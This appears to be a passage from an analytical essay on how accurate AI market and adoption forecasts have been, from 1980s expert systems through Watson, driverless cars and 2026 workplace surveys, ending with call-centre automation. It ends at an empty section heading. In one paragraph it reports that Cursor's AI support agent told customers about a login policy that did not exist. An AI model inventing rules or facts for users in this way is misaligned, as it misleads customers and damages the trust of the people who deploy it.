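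Forecasters should be careful with the J-curve argument, because it can excuse a technology that has failed. A company in the dip and a company whose technology doesn't work are both spending money with no visible return. In the 1980s, buyers of expert systems also made large investments that their accounts did not record, and most of the systems Gill traced were gone before productivity could rise. The J-curve is a good reason not to treat two or three years of flat productivity as failure, but it isn't evidence of success. That evidence has to come from comparing companies that reorganised with those that only bought the software.

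### Is AI spreading faster?

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed representative samples of Americans aged 18 to 64 and compared the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly 40% had used generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three, when its use was first measured.

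The working paper of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimated that 23% of workers in late 2024 had used the technology for their job in the past week, and concluded that it had spread at work as fast as the personal computer. The journal version raised the estimate for the same period to 27% and concluded that the technology had spread faster than the computer at work. Both versions found that overall adoption, at work and at home, was faster than for the computer or the internet.

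Generative AI's faster adoption was to be expected, since a chatbot was free on a machine that most people already owned, while a personal computer in the early 1980s cost thousands of dollars. The comparison also depends on the starting date. Bick and colleagues count from each technology's first mass-market product, which for the personal computer means IBM's 1981 model. Counting from the Apple II of 1977 would add four years to the computer's adoption time, and counting from GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to developers in 2020, would add about two years to generative AI's.

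None of this shows where adoption will level off. The two technologies with a growth rate of 0.5 in the table above also spread equally fast at first. Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI still assisted with only 1% to 5% of all work hours, and that the time savings users reported came to 1.4% of all work hours, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week if spread over every worker.

Adoption curves also differ between places. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares surveys of workers and companies in Europe and the United States and finds a gap in adoption. As with hybrid corn, a single national or global curve can average together places where adoption started at different times, grew at different rates, and perhaps has different ceilings.

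Fitting a curve also requires figures that measure the same thing each year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies* puts overall use among Americans at 62% in May 2026 and still rising. But of the surveys it tracks, one shows use at work falling and two others show it still rising towards 50%. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the falling series would conclude that adoption at work had already reached its ceiling, but would conclude the opposite from either of the others.

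## How accurate were AI adoption forecasts made before ChatGPT?

Companies and investors want forecasts of AI sales and adoption, even though early data are a poor guide to where adoption will level off. Market researchers, executives and scientists have supplied these forecasts for forty years. Most were too high, several by a factor of ten or more. Forecasts of AI's capabilities have a more mixed record, and in the years just before ChatGPT they were often too low.

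The simplest way to measure a forecast's error is to divide the forecast by the outcome. For example, a forecast of $800 million for a market that reaches $200 million is too high by a factor of four. This works only if both numbers cover the same things, which they seldom do in this field.

### The market forecasts of the 1980s

The research firm INPUT made one of the more careful forecasts. Its *Information Services Markets* (1985) put spending on AI software and services at $65 million in 1984 and $115 million in 1985, and forecast $885 million for 1990. The 1990 total consisted of $455 million for expert-system applications, $230 million for expert-system tools and AI programming languages, and $200 million for natural-language systems such as INTELLECT. (A later chapter gives $445 million for the applications, but the parts add up to the total only with $455 million.) INPUT included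 custom programming but excluded robots, vision systems, simple speech recognition and hardware sold without software. Its analysts interviewed vendors and read the press, but did not interview customers.

Nobody measured exactly the same market in 1990, so the forecasts can only be checked against figures that partly match. For tools, the best source is Paul Harmon, who edited a newsletter for people who managed and built expert systems. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), he estimated that American vendors earned $80.5 million from tools in 1989 and would earn $108.5 million in 1990. The 1990 estimate is a little under half of INPUT's $230 million. For natural language, the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* gives $64 million for 1993, a third of what INPUT had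 expected three years earlier, even though the Commerce figure includes speech recognition.

The Department of Commerce also estimated the North American market for expert systems at $350 million in 1993. That included $171 million of in-house development, which a count of purchases like INPUT's would leave out. The remaining $180 million or so compares with the $685 million that INPUT had forecast for applications and tools together in 1990.

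INPUT's analysts had noticed many of the obstacles. They wrote that some tools cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation to run them, that trained knowledge engineers were scarce, and that maintenance could make some expert systems uneconomical. They also warned that teaching a natural-language system a company's vocabulary might take longer than teaching its staff a query language. They still forecast growth of 50% a year, which would multiply the market by 7.6 over five years. If the market had instead reached about $400 million, it would have grown by 28% a year, and the forecast would have been more than twice the actual figure.

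The $400 million figure comes from Phillips, who averaged published revenue estimates for the AI industry and found that reputable magazines gave very different numbers for the same year. She also collected 1986 forecasts for the AI market in 1990, which ranged from $2 billion (*Financial World* magazine) to $12 billion (the consulting firm Arthur D. Little). Gill describes a $4 billion forecast as too high by an order of magnitude. That forecast falls within Phillips's range, and a tenth of it is also $400 million. Gill doesn't name the forecaster or the target year in his abstract, and people who quote the forecast usually quote Gill.

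Arthur D. Little also made a longer-range forecast, reported in Associated Press' *A Reasonable Expectation* (1986), that "thinking" computers would be a $126 billion business by 2005, with electronic brains in almost every car, home and office. According to a longer version of the story (Associated Press, 1986), the American business was then worth $250 million a year, so it would have had to grow about 500-fold in 19 years. McKellar's *Artificial intelligence* reports an estimate by the research firm BCC of $11.9 billion worldwide in 2002.

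The Government of Canada (1985) told businesses that the world market for expert systems could exceed US$1.2 billion within five years. By an American estimate, the world market for all AI was about $900 million in 1993.

| Forecast | Predicted | For | Closest later estimate | Too high by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPUT, 1985, expert-system tools and AI languages | $230 million | 1990 | $80.5 million, tools only, 1989 | 2 to 3 |
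| INPUT, 1985, natural-language systems | $200 million | 1990 | $64 million, 1993 | 3 |
| INPUT, 1985, all AI software and services | $885 million | 1990 | $400 million, very rough | 2 |
| *Financial World*, 1986, AI | $2 billion | 1990 | $400 million, very rough | 5 |
| Arthur D. Little, 1986, AI | $12 billion | 1990 | $400 million, very rough | 30 |
| Unnamed forecaster in Gill | $4 billion | Not stated | A tenth of that | 10 |
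| Government of Canada, 1985, expert systems worldwide | $1.2 billion | 1990 | $350 million in North America, 1993 | 2 or more |
| Arthur D. Little, 1986, "thinking" computers | $126 billion | 2005 | $11.9 billion, 2002 | Up to 10 |
| Harmon, 1989, mid-sized tools sold | 7,000 | 1989 | 4,500 | 1.6 |
| Harmon, 1989, mainframe tools sold | 400 | 1989 | 237 | 1.7 |

The factors in the last column are imprecise because forecasters disagreed about the size of the market at the time. INPUT had expected total American spending on AI software and services to be $200 million in 1986. Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) found that research firms' estimates of American spending on expert systems alone that year ranged from $400 million to $1 billion. Much of the gap probably arose because some firms counted computers and others did not. A forecast that missed by a factor of two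 or three may therefore have been no worse than the measurements, but a miss by a factor of 30 is too large to explain this way.

INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986) forecast that AI spending in France, Italy, Britain and West Germany would grow from nearly $80 million to more than $800 million in five years. It argued that AI must have a serious commercial future unless all the governments and computer makers that had invested in it had "got it wrong and wasted a lot of money". Such investment is weak evidence of demand, because the investors were relying on forecasts too.

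Disappointment with one AI technique did not make the next forecast more modest. In the early 1990s, Tech Monitor described the failure of knowledge-based systems as one of the computer industry's biggest disappointments of the 1980s. It then reported a forecast by Market Intelligence Research that the market for neural networks and fuzzy logic, two newer AI techniques, would grow from just over $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion in 1998. At that rate, the market would have passed $800 million in 1993, but the Department of Commerce estimated that year's market at $150 million.

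### A forecaster who kept score

Harmon is unusual because he reviewed his old predictions each year and published the results. For 1989 he had projected sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools, which ran on personal computers and workstations and mostly cost between $5,000 and $8,000. He estimated actual sales at 4,500. Part of the error came from his 1988 sales figure, also 4,500. He later realised that it included some European sales and that the American figure was about 3,500. With the same growth rate and the corrected figure, he would have forecast about 5,400, which is 20% too high instead of 56%.

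His revenue forecasts were closer. He expected mainframe tools to bring in $25 million and they brought in about $22 million, although vendors sold far fewer copies than he had projected. For tools written in Lisp, he projected $23 million and estimated that they brought in $22.5 million. But these estimates are uncertain. He put 1989 revenue from mid-sized tools at $30 million in his text and $23.5 million in his table, and he described his method as putting the data together and massaging it until it seemed consistent.

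Harmon also scored eleven general predictions for 1989, and gave himself eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. The two he marked wrong were specific: that there would be a wave of impressive tools for the Macintosh, and that one product would dominate. Several of those he marked right would have been hard to get wrong, such as slow growth in the overall market. He also marked as right his prediction that Lisp machine vendors and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear", although he estimated that sales of Lisp tools had risen from about 900 to about 970. He had widened the category in the meantime, so like-for-like sales may have fallen a little, but they had not disappeared.

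Encouraged by this score, Harmon declared that the AI winter was over and that the surviving vendors would soon have some prosperous years. The Department of Commerce found that vendors' AI revenue did more than double between 1988 and 1993. But from 1989 to 1992, the vendors it surveyed made a profit only in 1990, the year Harmon was writing about. Four large vendors whose accounts it checked separately lost $106 million on sales of $473 million over six years.

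### Watson's ten billion dollars

In January 2014, the Wall Street Journal reported on the transcript of an internal IBM call from the previous October. According to the summary in IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* (2014), chief executive Virginia Rometty had told executives that the goal was for Watson to bring in $10 billion in annual revenue within ten years. It had so far brought in less than $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *IBM struggling to monetize Watson* (2014), published a day after the Journal's story, reported that the plan was for $1 billion a year by 2018. It also gave 2018 as the deadline for the $10 billion goal, which was five years too early.

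Both figures fit steady growth of 58% a year, which turns $100 million into $1 billion in five years and $10 billion in ten. They therefore look more like an extrapolation towards a round number than an estimate of what hospitals, banks and insurers would buy.

Outsiders could soon roughly check the forecast. In September 2014 the head of the Watson group said that Watson had "dozens" of paying customers and that IBM aimed to sign one or two more a week (Lev-Ram, 2014, *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty gets past the Big Blues*). At two a week, IBM would have had about 500 customers by the end of 2018 and would have needed $2 million a year from each to reach $1 billion. By 2023 it would have had about 1,000 and would have needed $10 million a year from each to reach $10 billion. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the customer IBM mentioned most often, was a partner and paid nothing.

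In 2013, researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering presented results in which IBM's Watson found all the key data in a patient's records less than half the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (2014). A Watson executive at IBM told the magazine that the only way to refine the system was to put it to work early.

The size of the miss is unknown because IBM would not disclose Watson's revenue (Fortune, 2016). IBM sold Watson's health business, once its flagship, in 2022. In October 2023, ten years after Rometty's call, IBM told investors that its generative AI business, sold as watsonx, amounted to "low hundreds of millions" of dollars for the quarter. That figure covers signed contracts for a largely new product, not revenue. Journalists and investors read Rometty's target as a forecast, but she had set it as a goal for her managers, and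 a chief executive may set a goal she thinks unlikely to be met to motivate people.

### Voice search and chatbots in 2020

Many marketing articles from the late 2010s predicted that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020, usually crediting the measurement company comScore. But the prediction came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who told Fast Company in 2014 that in five years at least half of all searches would be "through images or speech". People who repeated it dropped the images, changed the date to 2020 and presented his guess as a statistic.

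No search company published the share of searches made by voice in 2020. Google said in 2016 that 20% of searches in its mobile app in the United States were by voice, a figure that excludes searches typed on computers. The forecast for 2020 was probably at least double the actual share, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

The meaning of a Gartner forecast changed in a similar way. In 2011 Gartner predicted that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their relationship with a company without dealing with a human, including through websites, apps and cash machines. Chatbot sellers later quoted this as a prediction that AI would handle 85% of customer service. When Gartner surveyed customers in 2019, only 9% said they had solved their problem entirely through self-service. The two percentages measure different things, since a customer might check a bank balance online a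 hundred times and phone once about a stolen card. But self-service was still far from handling 85% of the problems people most wanted to solve.

Gartner also made a more modest forecast in 2018, that a quarter of customer service operations would use virtual assistants by 2020, up from under 2% in 2017. This may well have been too low. A small survey Gartner published in 2022 found that 54% of respondents were using some form of chatbot or assistant, though that was two years after the target date and the definition was broad. This forecast counted companies that had installed a product, whereas the 85% forecast concerned how much of the work the products did.

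### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, but added that it might take ten.

American hospitals did not follow the advice, and by 2025 they were short of radiologists. Training programmes offered a record of about 1,200 places that year, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

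He was partly right about image analysis. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. But his conclusion that fewer radiologists would be needed assumed that reading scans was most of the job, that hospitals would let software work alone, and that the number of scans would not grow. If medical schools had acted on his forecast, they would have turned away students who would have qualified during a shortage.

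Forecasts of driverless cars varied more than people remember. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in one within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Brin's forecast was off by about three years, which is good for a technology that nobody had ever sold.

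Forecasts of how widely people would use driverless cars were far worse. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote in 2016 that most Lyft rides would be in autonomous cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Five years after Zimmer's deadline, that was equal to about 3% of the roughly 18 million weekly rides Lyft was providing in mid-2025. Still, it would also have been wrong to conclude in 2021 that driverless taxis were a fantasy.

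| Forecast | Predicted | For | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2011 | Customers manage 85% of dealings with companies without a human | 2020 | 9% solved their problem wholly by self-service in 2019; a different measure |
| Brin, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in driverless cars | 2017 | Public service near Phoenix from 2020; three years late |
| IBM, 2013 | Watson earns $10 billion a year | 2023 | Revenue never published; the health business sold in 2022 |
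| Ng, 2014 | Half of searches by speech or image | 2019 | 20% by voice in Google's American app in 2016; no later figure |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021 to 2026 | True of some narrow tasks; more radiologists than before |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Most Lyft rides autonomous | 2021 | Almost none |
| Gartner, 2018 | 25% of customer service operations use virtual assistants | 2020 | 54% in a small survey in 2022; perhaps too low |
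| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None until a small service began in 2025 |

### The 47% that was not a forecast of job losses

In the best-known estimate from this literature, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of American jobs in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two" (*The Future of Employment*, 2013).

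Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read official task descriptions for 70 occupations and labelled each occupation as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine traits of each occupation, such as how much originality, negotiation or finger dexterity it required. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and their 47% figure is the share of US employment in occupations that scored above 70%.

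Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because that would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Newspapers nevertheless reported that robots would take half of all jobs. American payrolls grew by about 20 million in the following ten years, which refutes the newspapers' version but not the paper. However, a paper that says only what is technically possible is very hard to refute, and Frey and Osborne's phrase about a decade or two invited people to read theirs as a prediction.

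In 2016, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged the estimate itself. They pointed out that people in the same occupation do different tasks, and that many in "automatable" occupations spend part of the day on things machines do badly. Using surveys of individual workers' tasks, they estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

Frey and Osborne were probably too cautious about some occupations. They gave writers a 3.8% chance of automation and application software developers a 4.2% chance, since both jobs need originality. Drafting text and writing code were among the tasks that language models did first and best. In 2023 Frey and Osborne acknowledged that generative AI had weakened some of the barriers to automation in their model.

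### What studies of many forecasts found

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, so a few researchers have scored whole collections. Richard Albright (2002) checked 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered, in 1967, very likely by 2000. His panel of judges decided that fewer than half had happened, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Most of these forecasts were that something would exist, not that most people would use it.

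Forecasters can be very generous when they grade their own predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed his predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and counted 86% as correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers mark the same book's predictions, and they judged about 42% true or weakly true. The gap is a reason to discount Harmon's count of eight out of eleven as well.

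Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had earlier collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that the predictions contradicted each other but not which were right.

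Collections like this also over-represent certain people. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, an essay published by the funder Coefficient Giving, describes how the field's founders believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Later histories often present the views of a handful of such researchers as those of the whole field, which exaggerates how optimistic it was. The founders' forecast about chess was much better than their forecast about intelligence, because chess programs did become great but did not provide the expected insight into human thought.

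The best survey of experts before ChatGPT was done in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks as well as people.

| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant | About 2022 | Not achieved by then |
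| Write a simple program such as a sorting routine | About 2024 | Achieved by about 2021 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Achieved by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | In December 2025 a system from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems, some after the time limit |

The experts were too optimistic about manual tasks and too pessimistic about language and mathematics. All these questions were about what AI would be able to do, so even perfect answers would not have shown how many people would use it.

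### Forecasts that were too low

Underestimates of AI are less famous than overestimates but not rare. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard to program. Six years later Google announced that its self-driving cars had driven 140,000 miles. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine might beat a top player in ten years, but one did so in two.

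The largest systematic underestimates came in the last years before ChatGPT, from forecasters with good reputations. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores for June 2022. They expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system had scored 6.9%, but the result was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they had forecast on a third test, which measured whether image software could withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

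The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022 with 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting politics and economics. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events given a 2% chance should happen about one time in fifty. But across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, the superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to the results that occurred, and the experts about 25%.

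Most dramatic claims about technology fail, so expecting little change is usually sensible. These forecasters probably erred by applying that habit to test scores, which had begun to rise quickly as companies spent more on training. The sales and adoption figures in the earlier tables, by contrast, depended on customers, budgets and regulators.

### Who makes forecasts, and which ones people remember

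Arthur D. Little, which produced the highest forecasts of 1986, had an AI centre that built systems for clients including NASA. Harmon listed the firm among the largest consultancies working on expert systems. Its analysts may have believed their forecasts, but a manager who read that AI would be worth $126 billion was more likely to hire an AI consultant. Phillips describes the same incentive among the vendors. Their executives had no reason to correct the press while its stories were bringing in customers and investment, and several companies used the excitement to sell shares to the public.

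Vendors also supplied the data. When Butler Cox asked suppliers how many applications their customers had built, the answers totaled 4,400, but two suppliers claimed 3,500 of those. Harmon published his review of 1989 late because vendors who had cooperated quickly in earlier years had become very reluctant, partly due to disappointing sales. Forecasters who rely on vendors will therefore tend to get more data in good years than in bad ones.

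Inside companies, forecasts often came from people whose jobs depended on the technology. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* quotes the head of Du Pont's AI programme, who had 200 systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990.

Sceptics have incentives too, since a columnist who mocks a fashionable technology gets readers and rarely has to give a date. But some cautious forecasts came from firms that would have profited from excitement. In 1983 Butler Cox, a London consultancy, told its corporate subscribers that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing for five years, and advised most of them to run only small experiments. Four years later it could fairly say that it had been right. It then told the same subscribers that there was "no doubt" the technology was ready. At the time, 13% of the 104 members who answered its questionnaire had a system in operation. By 1992 most of the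 expert systems in Gill's sample had fallen out of use.

Hardly anyone quotes the 1983 advice today. Journalists have little reason to cover a forecast that little will happen, either when it is made or when it comes true. Hinton's remark was vivid, and journalists could ridicule it when it failed. INPUT had also predicted the swing in opinion. Another of its reports, INPUT (1985), repeated the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's observation that people tend "to first overrate and then undervalue" such inventions. INPUT's analysts were certain that expert systems would go through the same cycle, but wrote that they could not tell how far it had progressed.

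## Is the spread of language models following the earlier pattern?

More than a billion people now use AI, most of them through a chatbot or a search engine. No earlier question-answering product had nearly as many users. Yet in 2026 surveys, most companies report that AI has had no effect on their profits, and several confident forecasts made since ChatGPT's release have already proved wrong, some too high and others too low.

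### What changed and what did not

In the earlier booms, people had to prepare each new subject by hand. Digital's staff wrote thousands of rules for XCON, Ask Jeeves spent three to four months on each corporate customer, and doctors trained Watson for Oncology one cancer at a time. One language model can discuss drug doses, parking fines and SQL without anyone writing rules for each subject.

A company that wants a language model to answer its customers usually adds a search step, called retrieval. Ordinary software finds the passages in the company's documents that are most relevant to a question and passes them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. Suppose a furniture shop wants to automate its replies to questions about returns. With the intent matching that Siri and Alexa used, its developers would list ways of asking to return a sofa, write the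 reply, and then do the same for mattresses. With a language model, they supply the returns policy, adding a page to cover mattresses, and the model can deal with messages like "it smells odd and I've had it three weeks".

The model can still give wrong answers that read as fluently as right ones. In April 2025, the AI support agent for the code editor Cursor told customers who kept getting logged out that a new policy limited them to one device. The policy didn't exist, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Before the furniture shop's model can issue refunds, programmers must also give it access to the order records, a way to confirm who is asking, and a limit on how much it can refund. Each company needs this work done for its own systems, as hospitals did when they connected Watson to their records.

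Checking a model's answers can take as much time as the model saves. Suppose a company gets 10,000 emails a month and its staff spend six minutes answering each one, or 1,000 hours in total. A model drafts every reply and gets 95% right. If a person can check a draft in two minutes, checking takes 333 hours and rewriting the 500 bad drafts takes 50, so the company saves more than 600 hours. If the person has to look up the same order and read the same policy to check a draft, checking also takes six minutes and the company saves nothing. If nobody checks, 500 customers a month get a wrong answer.

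Language models also cost money each time someone uses them, whereas hand-written rules cost almost nothing per use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of respondents to the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey said running costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI.

### Why the adoption figures differ

Estimates of adoption in 2026 run from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because the surveys put different questions to different people.

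The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 of a sample of 1.2 million and asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their own job. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist 2026) reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which continues the surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming. McKinsey asks managers and staff around the world whether their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

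| Survey | What counted as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all US employers | AI in any function, past two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, firms with 250 or more staff | The same, average of six rounds | To early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| GenAI Adoption Tracker, US workers | Used generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45.2% |
| Gallup, US employees | Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
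| Gallup, US employees | Uses AI at work daily | August 2026 | 16% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, firms in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, organisations worldwide | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | 89% |

The 24.6% comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the Census data, which puts the share at 17.3% in November 2025. The Census Bureau counts a café with three staff and a bank with 50,000 as one business each. If a country has 90 firms with five workers each and ten firms with 500, and 20% of the small firms and 40% of the large ones use AI, then 22% of firms use AI but 38% of workers have an employer that does. McKinsey's survey gives large organisations more weight. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36% of the survey's 1,719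 respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and people who answer a consultancy's questions about AI are probably keener on it than most.

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Ramp, which sells payment cards to businesses, objected in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that a software company would not know how to answer, and that the question left out finance, sales and customer service. The new wording raised the reported share of businesses using AI from about 10% to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Ramp's own figure, 46.6%, is the share of its customers that spend money on AI. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order required it to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Anyone who fits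 an adoption curve to the Bureau's series now has to account for both changes.

### How much people use it

At Ask Jeeves, the number of visitors doubled in a year while the questions per visitor fell by a third. In Gallup's figures for US employees, by contrast, daily use of AI at work has grown faster than overall use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 45% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* gives shares of 50% and 13% for February 2026. By August 2026 they were 53% and 16%, so the number of users grew by about 18% in a year and the number of daily users by 60%.

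The tracker's figures also show deeper use. Generative AI assisted with an estimated 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026, up from 1% to 5% in late 2024. Since 45.2% of workers used it, the average user had its help for about 14% of their hours, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Reported time savings, averaged over all workers including non-users, rose from 34 to 53 minutes a week, or 2.2% of work hours. Workers estimated these savings themselves, and it is hard to judge accurately how much longer a task would have taken without AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, but executives may spend more of their week in meetings than other workers do.

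*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. In organisations that have introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works.

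Company results have changed less. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as in 2025. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. AI can help workers without raising their employer's profit, because profit rises only if the company sells more or spends less. If AI saves an accounts clerk 53 minutes a week and she spends them on tidier spreadsheets, profit stays the same. Flat profits could also be the dip at the start of the J-curve.

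### Call centres as the test case

Call centres are where machines that answer questions would be most likely to replace workers, because answering questions is most of the job. Employers also have a strong financial motive. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent.

Some executives expected call-centre work to collapse quickly. K. Krithivasan, head of the Indian outsourcing company TCS, told the Financial Times in April 2024 that there could be "minimal" need for call centres in as little as a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman said customer support would be "totally gone", but gave no date against which to check the forecast (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Other forecasts collected in Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*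 range from a loss of a few percent to half of all call-centre jobs within a decade.

Call center jobs have started to disappear, but slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, all in the last two years, and the latest fall was the steepest. Over about two and a half years, the decline from the peak averages roughly 2% a year, far less than what Krithivasan described.

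AI is probably one cause of the decline in call-centre jobs. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to track other office work, but after ChatGPT's launch it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slowdown would have hit both. But the decline began in rich countries, where companies have been moving such work abroad for decades, and Revelio's comparison can't distinguish calls answered by machines from calls customers no longer needed to make. The fall may be faster in the United States. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* cites a count of about 2.6 million customer-contact workers in 2025, already below the government's projection for 2034. Simple AI sells automated calls, and the comparison with the projection holds only if both figures cover the same jobs.

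Call centres in the Philippines, which serve much of the English-speaking world, have kept hiring. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J. C. Punongbayan reports that the country's contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. He warns that the industry might have grown faster without AI. The industry association has cut its target for all outsourcing jobs in 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the old target was probably too ambitious anyway, since it required growth of 9.6% a year when actual growth was 3.7%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may even help offshore workers, because lower language barriers make it easier for companies to trade labour across borders.

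AI that helps support agents has a different effect from AI that replaces them. Punongbayan cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15%, with the biggest gains for beginners. A company could then solve the same number of problems with about 13% fewer agents (1/1.15 is 0.87), or keep all its agents and solve more.

Most published figures for what AI agents can do alone come from the companies that sell or use them. The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, equal to the work of 700 agents. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, reported average resolution rates of about half in early 2025 and about two-thirds later that year. This is progress from the roughly 30% that Facebook's bots managed in 2017, but Intercom counts a conversation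 as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Suppose 40 customers in 100 confirm that their problem is solved, 25 leave silently and 35 ask for a person. The vendor would report a rate of 65%, but if ten of the silent customers gave up and telephoned the next day, the true rate would be 55%. A company could check for this by matching chats with later calls, but vendors seldom publish such figures.

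Some companies cut staff too early. Klarna's chief executive said in May 2025 that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August and apologised, because call volumes had not fallen as it expected. Neither case shows that the technology failed. Klarna said later in 2025 that its assistant was doing the work of more than 800 agents, and Salesforce cut about 4,000 support jobs and did not reverse the cuts.

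### Answers inside the search engine

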